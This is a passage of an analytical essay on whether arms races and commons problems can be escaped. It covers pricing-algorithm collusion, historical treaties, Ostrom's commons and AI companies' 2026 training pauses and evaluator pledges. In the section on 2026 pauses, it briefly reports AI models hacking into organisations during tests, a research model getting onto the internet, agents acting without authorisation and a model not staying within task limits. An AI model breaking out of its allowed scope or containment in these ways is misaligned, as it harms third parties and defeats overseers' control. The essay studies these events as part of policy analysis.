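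These agents readily made and broke agreements, much as Stigler expected of human cartels. Customers might benefit from such cheating, but it would be a serious problem if agents like these managed a safety agreement between AI companies. The companies would still need to verify compliance.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster.

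Their 2020 working paper found that margins rose by about 9% after a station adopted the software if it had competitors nearby, but didn't rise if it had none. This suggests that the software wasn't just better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted it, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of, say, 8 cents a litre, that would cost drivers a little over 2 cents more per litre. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the algorithms were gradually learning not to undercut each other.

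Because the researchers inferred who used the software, they may have misclassified some stations. Prices may also have risen without collusion. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that prices can rise just because one seller is known to match any cut immediately, which leaves its rival little reason to make one. The year's delay is some evidence against this explanation, since software can match prices from its first day. Which explanation is right makes no difference to drivers, but it would matter to a court, because only an agreement is illegal.

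### RealPage and the new pricing laws

Regulators have had more success where competitors shared the same software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program drew on private data from competing landlords, and in August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They claimed that competing landlords were in effect letting one adviser set their rents. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month.

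RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the company from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data it trains its models on must be at least a year old. RealPage also has to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents, and California passed a wider law against using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or forcing anyone to follow its prices.

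The authorities were therefore able to respond, and cases like this are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the inevitability thesis. But they took three years from the first public report to reach a settlement, even though the harm was easy to measure and reverse, the victims could vote, and a single company supplied the software. In an unsafe race between AI developers in two countries, the authorities would have none of these advantages, except perhaps that the victims could vote.

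The new rules also do little about algorithms that independently learn to collude. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software, because the guests who sued no longer claimed that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. Calvano's algorithms share neither data nor a software supplier, so they would be even harder to challenge. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law should instead ban algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices. Regulators could test for this by feeding an algorithm a rival's price cut and seeing how it responds, much as Calvano's team did. With language models they would also have to test the instructions, since a company could change how its agent sets prices by adding one innocent-looking sentence.

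## How earlier races and shared-resource problems turned out

American regulators could make RealPage change its software because American law binds every company involved. Rival states have no authority above them, so their past agreements are the closest available test of premise 4, the claim that competitors can't make each other keep a promise of mutual restraint. The table covers five attempts at such agreements.

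| | Who gained from defecting | Parties | Could others see a breach? | What enforced the agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval treaties, 1922–36** | A navy that outbuilt its rivals | 5 | Usually, though not small excesses | The threat to build more ships | Few new battleships until Japan left |
| **Nuclear weapons, 1963 onwards** | States that wanted security or dominance | 2 for the main arms limits, about 190 for non-proliferation | Tests and missiles yes, secret programmes often late | Deterrence, inspections, superpower pressure | Nine nuclear states, and far fewer warheads than in 1986 |
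| **Biological weapons, 1972 onwards** | A state that wanted a secret weapon | About 190 today | Rarely | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| **Ozone (Montreal Protocol), 1987 onwards** | Countries that kept making cheap chemicals | 24 at first, now every UN member | Yes | A trade ban, and money for poorer members | Emissions fell by over 95% |
| **Greenhouse gases, 1992 onwards** | Nearly everyone who burns cheap fuel | Nearly every country | Mostly | Nothing effective | Emissions kept rising |

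A single clear case of escape would refute the claim that nobody ever gets out of such a trap. But a case counts only if the parties were trapped to begin with, and that is doubtful for the most famous success.

### Ozone and the climate

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. According to Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the treaty to cost Americans $21 billion and bring them $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars, largely by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion.

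Sunstein notes that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good, but its figure would have to be about 65 times too high before acting alone stopped being worthwhile. The United States, which had used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the 1970s, was therefore better off cutting them whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A small country had more reason to stay out, because its own cuts would hardly affect the ozone layer and it might attract factories from countries that had joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives much of the credit for getting countries to join to the treaty's ban on trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. Suppose that staying out saves a country 5, and that losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it 20. It loses its trade with members if it stays out,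 and with non-members if it joins. Joining is then worthwhile only once members account for more than five eighths of that trade. So the ban can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to stay out whatever the others do, into an assurance game, in which each prefers to join if enough others do.

Members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because carrying it out would have served their own interest by keeping production from moving abroad. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements, and by 2007 rich countries had paid poorer ones $2.27 billion to comply. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, where the government acted against illegal producers,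 and emissions fell again.

Greenhouse gases are a much harder problem. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions had risen 32% by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, and according to Barrett none did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average. The United States never ratified it. Russia did, but its industry had shrunk so much that in 2005 its emissions were already 29% below its limit.

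The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for excess emissions was a weak deterrent. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. But no country had to accept a limit for the next period, so an offender could demand a generous one or leave. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed met their obligations, some by buying permits from others. This fits Barrett's argument that a treaty needs broad membership, compliance and deep cuts, and that improving one often makes another worse.

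Barrett contrasts the Kyoto Protocol with a dispute over steel. When the United States imposed illegal steel tariffs in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. A trade penalty can target the offender, but a country that burned more coal to punish another for breaking a climate agreement would harm everyone, including itself. The threat to resume an AI race has the same defect if racing endangers everybody.

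The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalties. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett thinks it doesn't give countries the assurance they want that others will contribute. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two thirds higher than in 1990. They have grown more slowly in recent years, partly because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become much cheaper. As with CFCs, better substitutes may do more to limit emissions than promises have.

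### Treaties to limit weapons

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battle fleets that they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of this building. It allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Nobody inspected the shipyards, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Navies cheated in small ways by understating the weight of their ships. The treaty also limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed in building them until another treaty limited the number in 1930.

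In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty limit had been 35,000. The notice period warned the other navies, as it might in an agreement on AI, but it gave Japan no reason to stay. The other powers could punish Japan only by building more ships, and that didn't deter a government set on expansion.

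The first attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race failed. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The two sides didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could already destroy the other and could count the other's launchers by satellite. That agreement didn't limit warheads, so both sides built missiles that carried several. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly after the Cold War ended. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

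Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every other country has promised not to build them and accepts international inspectors. The inspectors have sometimes failed badly, as in Iraq, where they uncovered a large secret programme only after the country's defeat in 1991. American pressure also helped. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes while they depended on the United States for protection.

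The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had little solid proof of the programme until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another scientist who helped to run it, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check.

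This case strongly supports premise 4, but it counts against premise 3, the claim that whoever holds back alone will fall behind. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little extra value in biological ones. It didn't restart its program when it came to suspect the Soviet Union of developing them, and it doesn't seem to have lost anything as a result. Holding back alone is disastrous only if the weapon or technology given up is decisive.

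### Commons that their users govern

Elinor Ostrom, whose laboratory groups did better once they could talk, is best known for her field studies of shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. In a 1990 book, she described communities that had avoided ruining a shared resource by making their own rules, which many economists had assumed was impossible without government control or private ownership. From 1517, for example, the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

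In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began to list all the places and draw lots for them each September. Every day from then until January, each boat moved one place east, and after that they moved west, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The system needed almost no policing, because a cheat had to fish in a good spot, and the person whose turn it was would be there to object.

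Fishers at Bodrum, also in Turkey, had several competing kinds of boat and never managed to agree. Ostrom compared successes with failures like this one and found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more.
3. Most users have a say in changing the rules.
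4. The people who watch for cheating are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets the users organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

A 2010 review of 91 later studies found that most of the evidence supported these principles. These villagers kept their rules for generations even though they could gain by cheating, which is strong evidence against the claim that such traps are inescapable.

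The principles are harder to apply to the United States and China. Two powers should find it easier to watch each other than a hundred fishers do, but they have no government above them and no long habit of trust. Small penalties, such as a village's warning over one extra cow, also work only if a first offence does little harm. If a first offence gave one country a decisive lead in AI, there might be nobody able to punish a second. Ostrom and four colleagues added in 1999 that global problems call for caution because people have only one planet to experiment on. The villages had centuries of trial and error, and if one failed, the rest survived.

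The principles probably suit a group of AI companies in one country better. The companies could write detailed rules and watch each other, and a government could step in when a company ignored the penalties.

### Profitable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. So far it has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

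Nuclear power is probably the strongest example of restraint. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, some countries have given up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, as well as thousands of lives, by forgoing nuclear power. Power companies could have kept part of that money, so they had an incentive to build. France went on building reactors next door, and Italy paid more for its energy but survived. The restraint also reinforced itself, because companies that built fewer plants learned less about building them cheaply, which kept nuclear power uncompetitive.

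But this success may not be enough for AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so every country that refuses to build them reduces the danger. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, one country could cause a global disaster even if all the others held back.

The weakest case of restraint is geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a single large country's net gain would be only around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Much of that gain also lies in the future, so nobody has yet had to resist much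 temptation.

Geoengineering shows how a few people can hold back a technology at an early stage. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers on it a year because of a taboo. Then a prominent scientist broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents still stopped both of the outdoor experiments researchers attempted between 2010 and early 2023. This restraint now seems to be weakening. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology.

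Human challenge trials fall somewhere in between. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Running them might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. The boards that approve such trials get the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives sooner, so they have reason to refuse. It isn't clear, though, that a drug company would have earned much more by being early. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that Russia and China relaxed some of their vaccine rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but that those vaccines were less effective, so the two countries gained little by being first.

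AI Impacts says it is most unsure, in all these cases, about who could have captured the value. It expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. If that's right, AI is more tempting than any of the three.

### The case for technological determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the most careful version of the opposing view in 2015. He accepts that a village or even a country can refuse a technology for a long time. But he argues that military and economic competition sets the broad direction over long periods and across the whole world. Societies that adopt more powerful technologies conquer or outgrow those that don't, or frighten them into copying.

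Japan illustrates Dafoe's view. In the seventeenth century its rulers restricted gun-making and cut off most contact with foreigners, and for two centuries they faced no serious consequences. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Dafoe's view also has some statistical support. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) finds that governments promote new technology more when they worry about rising international competition. As evidence against the view, *No True Scotland*, a blog essay, collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that these deserve some weight. It also considers the objection that such cases are of little relevance to the modern world, where rivals are rarely out of reach.

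The naval treaties fit Dafoe's argument better than they seem to. They slowed the building of battleships but did not stop the development of aircraft carriers, which soon mattered more. The Americans and the Japanese built some of their carriers from large warships that they were no longer allowed to finish.

Even if Dafoe is right, the inevitability thesis doesn't follow. Competition can make the spread of a technology almost certain without making the result bad for everyone. The length of the delay needed also matters. If researchers need another twenty years to make powerful AI safe, a government can't use an argument about what happens over centuries to judge whether a twenty-year delay is possible.

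Another explanation for the successes is that restraint works only when countries have little to lose by it. The United States could give up CFCs for $21 billion and biological weapons for almost nothing. Giving up fossil fuels would have cost far more, and governments mostly didn't do it. No great power has given up its nuclear weapons either. This is a strong argument for inevitability, and its defenders should use it more.

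But the size of the prize doesn't explain everything. The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale to get a weapon that the Americans thought hardly worth having. South Korea and Taiwan had a great deal to gain from nuclear weapons and still held back, though a much stronger country was protecting them and could threaten to withdraw its protection. No country can do that to the United States or China. Five cases are also far too few to separate the effect of the prize from the effects of inspections, substitutes and the number of parties.

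### Races that nobody could have studied

Suppose a thousand planets each went through an arms race with a 50% chance of killing everyone. On the 500 or so that survived, every historian would correctly report that no race had ever ended in extinction. So the fact that no race has ended in extinction on Earth is almost no reassurance, which weakens the objection from AI Impacts that no known race has caused a disaster on that scale.

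Unlike extinction, a nuclear war would probably have left survivors to record it, so eighty years without one is some evidence that deterrence and treaties helped. Luck helped as well. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, though he had no way to be sure.

Treaties are a biased sample too. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little of them. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a treaty that required them to give up something they badly wanted. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people write more about arms races than about weapons that nobody bothered to build. For example, few people have heard of the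 1995 agreement that banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had made much use of them.

Some features of AI have no good precedent. In the five historical cases, the defectors broadly understood what they were getting and could control it, apart from accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk. An AI developer could win the race and then lose control of the system it built. If developers believed this, defection would be less attractive to them than in any earlier case.

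Other differences make restraint harder. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that a country that overfishes soon has fewer fish to catch, whereas a lead in AI may grow the longer it lasts. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House collection, add that AI is unusually poorly suited to arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Nuclear technology needs special facilities that inspectors can look for, but inspectors might have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to check what an AI system is for.

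In the same collection, James Fearon disputes many writers' view that the loser of an AI race, unlike the loser of a nuclear race, will be unable to retaliate. He argues that even a very advanced AI couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep them off computer networks. The attacker could also never rehearse its plan in reality. If Fearon is right, the loser would still be too dangerous to invade, and winning would be worth much less than total dominance. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders will act on their beliefs about whether the loser could retaliate, even if those beliefs are wrong.

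Agreement also took a long time. The naval powers signed their treaty 16 years after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. The superpowers took 27 years from the first atomic bomb to limit their missiles. Even the Montreal Protocol, with nearly everything in its favour, came 13 years after scientists first warned about CFCs. If an AI treaty also took 13 years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, governments would sign it in 2035.

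## What AI companies and governments have done so far

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed some of their own training for safety reasons, without waiting for a treaty. That same year, the American president and the Chinese government rejected calls for a general slowdown, and both companies kept releasing more capable models.

These events are the closest thing yet to a direct test of premise 3, the claim that a competitor who holds back alone falls behind. Defenders of the inevitability thesis predict that nobody will accept a delay that sets them back while rivals carry on. Their opponents expect restraint once the danger is visible. But a pause helps decide between them only if it puts the company at a disadvantage and the company had no selfish reason to stop. For example, an airline that grounds its planes after a crash is still competing with other airlines.

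### Promises and petitions

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had held to since 2023, to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was a setback for the optimists, because a firm that talks about safety more than most had made premise 3 its policy. The change may have mattered less than it seems, because Anthropic had always decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate.

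Anthropic's public position then moved the other way. On June 4, it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Xiao (2026), in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site Axios. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that no treaty obliged anyone else to join.

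By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international framework that could limit the speed of AI development, and wrote that competition was too fierce for any company to slow down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

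The petition is some evidence that many of the people building AI see the race as bad for everyone in it, since they would rather everyone slowed down. But signing a petition requires little sacrifice, so it doesn't show whether their companies would keep to an agreement. Demis Hassabis's answer about a joint pause didn't show this either, for the same reason.

### Pauses after something went wrong

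The companies' actions are better evidence than their words. The table covers the main cases of restraint in 2026.

| | Trigger | Length | Did a rival match it? | Selfish reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses some training, August** | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest run | Partly, by Anthropic | Lawsuits, lost customers |
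| **Anthropic pauses some training, August** | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Partly, by OpenAI | Lawsuits, lost customers |
| **OpenAI pauses training again, September** | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | No known match | Lawsuits, lost customers |
| **OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks | Indefinite | No known match | Few businesses would want such a product |
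| **Anthropic delays its next model, November** | No incident | At least six weeks | Too early to tell | Security work it needed anyway, support for a new law |

OpenAI describes the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, so the pause was partial.

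OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. It did estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work takes 100,000 chips, monitoring takes 20,000 more, which a less careful rival could use to get ahead. This may be better evidence of restraint than the pause, because OpenAI gives up that computing power for as long as it keeps monitoring.

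The September pause was shorter. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models, tightened security and used its own agents to look for remaining weaknesses. It resumed training on October 1, which was 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume.

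All of these pauses followed an accident or a failed test, and the companies had ordinary business reasons to act. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Victims can sue, and business customers may not want an agent that attacks other companies, so OpenAI could expect to pay for much of the harm itself. Askell and colleagues feared that the usual incentives for safe products would work poorly for AI. These pauses suggest that the incentives still work when the harm is visible and easy to trace, but they don't show that a company would let competitors get ahead to protect everyone else.

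The pauses were also small. OpenAI's lasted 25 days in total. A complete stop of that length would slow a company by about 7% over a year, and OpenAI didn't stop completely. By comparison, pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example means going at half speed.

There is little sign that one company's restraint led to another's. Anthropic's August measures came after its own models had misbehaved, so it might well have taken them even if OpenAI had done nothing. Rivals also had little chance to match OpenAI's August pause, because the two weeks were apparently over when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI then waited until October 23 to disclose that it had resumed training on October 1.

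### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. He left before his stock options had vested, which makes him one of the few people in this story who clearly gave something up for his position.

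Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

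Amodei proposed that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't slow training by themselves. The measures that would directly slow development depended on agreement from other companies and governments.

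Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Neither man had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes.

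Governments were less welcoming. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, and Meta also objected, according to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, an editorial in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. Share prices fell sharply, and the Trump adviser David Sacks accused the leading companies of wanting a cartel.

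These positions mostly match the interests of the people who hold them. Nvidia sells more chips in a race. Meta is behind and wouldn't want a slowdown to keep it there, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could use one to protect their lead. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and a reputation for caution might help or hurt those sales. The support from Musk and Hassabis, whose companies Alberto doesn't expect to catch the two leaders, is harder to explain by self-interest, but they gave up nothing by offering it.

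China's refusal is also weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks. In July, President Xi Jinping had spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI and called for international rules. But Amodei's terms would have kept China in second place. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China could reject that offer and still accept one that treated it and the United States alike.

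Trump's refusal supports premise 3 more directly, because he said that stopping would hand the lead to China, which is the reason the thesis predicts. He may also have been thinking of the economy. Xiao repeats an estimate that about 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on the prospects of AI.

### A delay without an accident

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Axios reported the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, adds that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay and that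 Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

This comes closer to what the optimists predicted. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

The six-week delay is also modest by Amodei's own standard. In September he had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If Anthropic delayed two models a year by six weeks each, it would take more than four years to accumulate one year of delay, and even that would help little if a rival reached those capabilities first.

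Anthropic had other reasons to wait. Its security work has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian report from Punto Informatico. A company about to train its most valuable model would want to fix the worst of these in any case, since a thief who copied the model would take much of its commercial value. The delay also gave Amodei something to cite when he asked Congress for a law in the same essay. Outsiders can't easily check whether the model would have been ready to train in November.

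Anthropic slowed down in only some areas. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. But Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian article that draws on the American broadcaster CNBC. It also began selling shares to the public that month. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Developers train models well before they release them, so those releases show little about how Google would respond to a rival's delay.

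When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now also waits 14 days before using that model for research on future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his company will accept alone. Some of the difference may be a bargaining position, since people who want a law often ask for more than they expect to get. But a company that wanted more caution and feared falling behind would behave this way too, so the difference is fairly good evidence that competition limits what a careful developer will do.

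### Would Amodei want everyone to stop?

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The worry about authoritarian states would then largely disappear, but Amodei's other two reasons for opposing a pause would remain. If those two are enough to make him oppose even a universal pause, competition isn't what keeps him from supporting one. In January, Amodei had agreed with Hassabis about supporting a pause that all competitors joined. That would be consistent with opposing an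 indefinite pause if he had a short one in mind, but he hasn't said so.

Amodei also argues that competition can make developers more careful, through a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices because they want the same staff. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic over a rival to tell the rival which safety practice persuaded them. After a few have done so, he writes, the rival almost always becomes more interested in that practice.

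This is a real objection to premise 2, because it means caution can bring an advantage. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also notes that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. The mechanism probably works best for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much. A rival that lets in evaluators to please its recruits loses much less than one that delays a model.

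### Have the evaluators started work?

The pledge on evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another. It is also relevant to premise 4, because Fudenberg and Koh suggest this kind of monitoring.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the choice was awkward because the companies already run a joint business group, and a number of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly.

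METR is a more independent choice. Six of its researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag's collection of reactions from the security industry, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about a full audit, but six people could probably check something simpler, such as whether Anthropic has started a large training run that it promised to delay.

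OpenAI took longer. On November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, it signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, looser commitment, the accord it signed at the White House. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hasn't fully delivered such access either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

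In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Evaluators rely on employees who will talk to them, so they would be less useful if employees believed that talking was risky, even if that belief was mistaken.

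Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. For now, the companies decide all three. Still, a few months earlier no leading developer had promised outsiders this kind of access, and two direct rivals have now begun to provide some of it. That is more progress on verification than premise 4 would suggest, although neither company has yet agreed to a limit for the evaluators to verify.

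### Which rules bind every competitor?

An opinion article in The Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, makes the usual argument for regulation, that caution stops being a disadvantage once every developer has to follow the same rules. As of the end of November 2026, no rule set the same limit on how fast every developer could advance AI.

| | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it limit speed? |
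|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord, September 2026** | Nobody, though six American companies signed | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| **US–China dialogue, September 2026** | Nobody | Warnings about serious incidents, exchange of best practices | No |
| **EU rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026** | Every developer that sells such models in the EU | Risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most powerful models | No, but can keep a model off the market |
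| **California law, in force since January 2026** | Large developers active in the state | A published safety plan and incident reports | No |
| **New York law, in force from January 2027** | Large developers active in the state | Much the same as California's | No |

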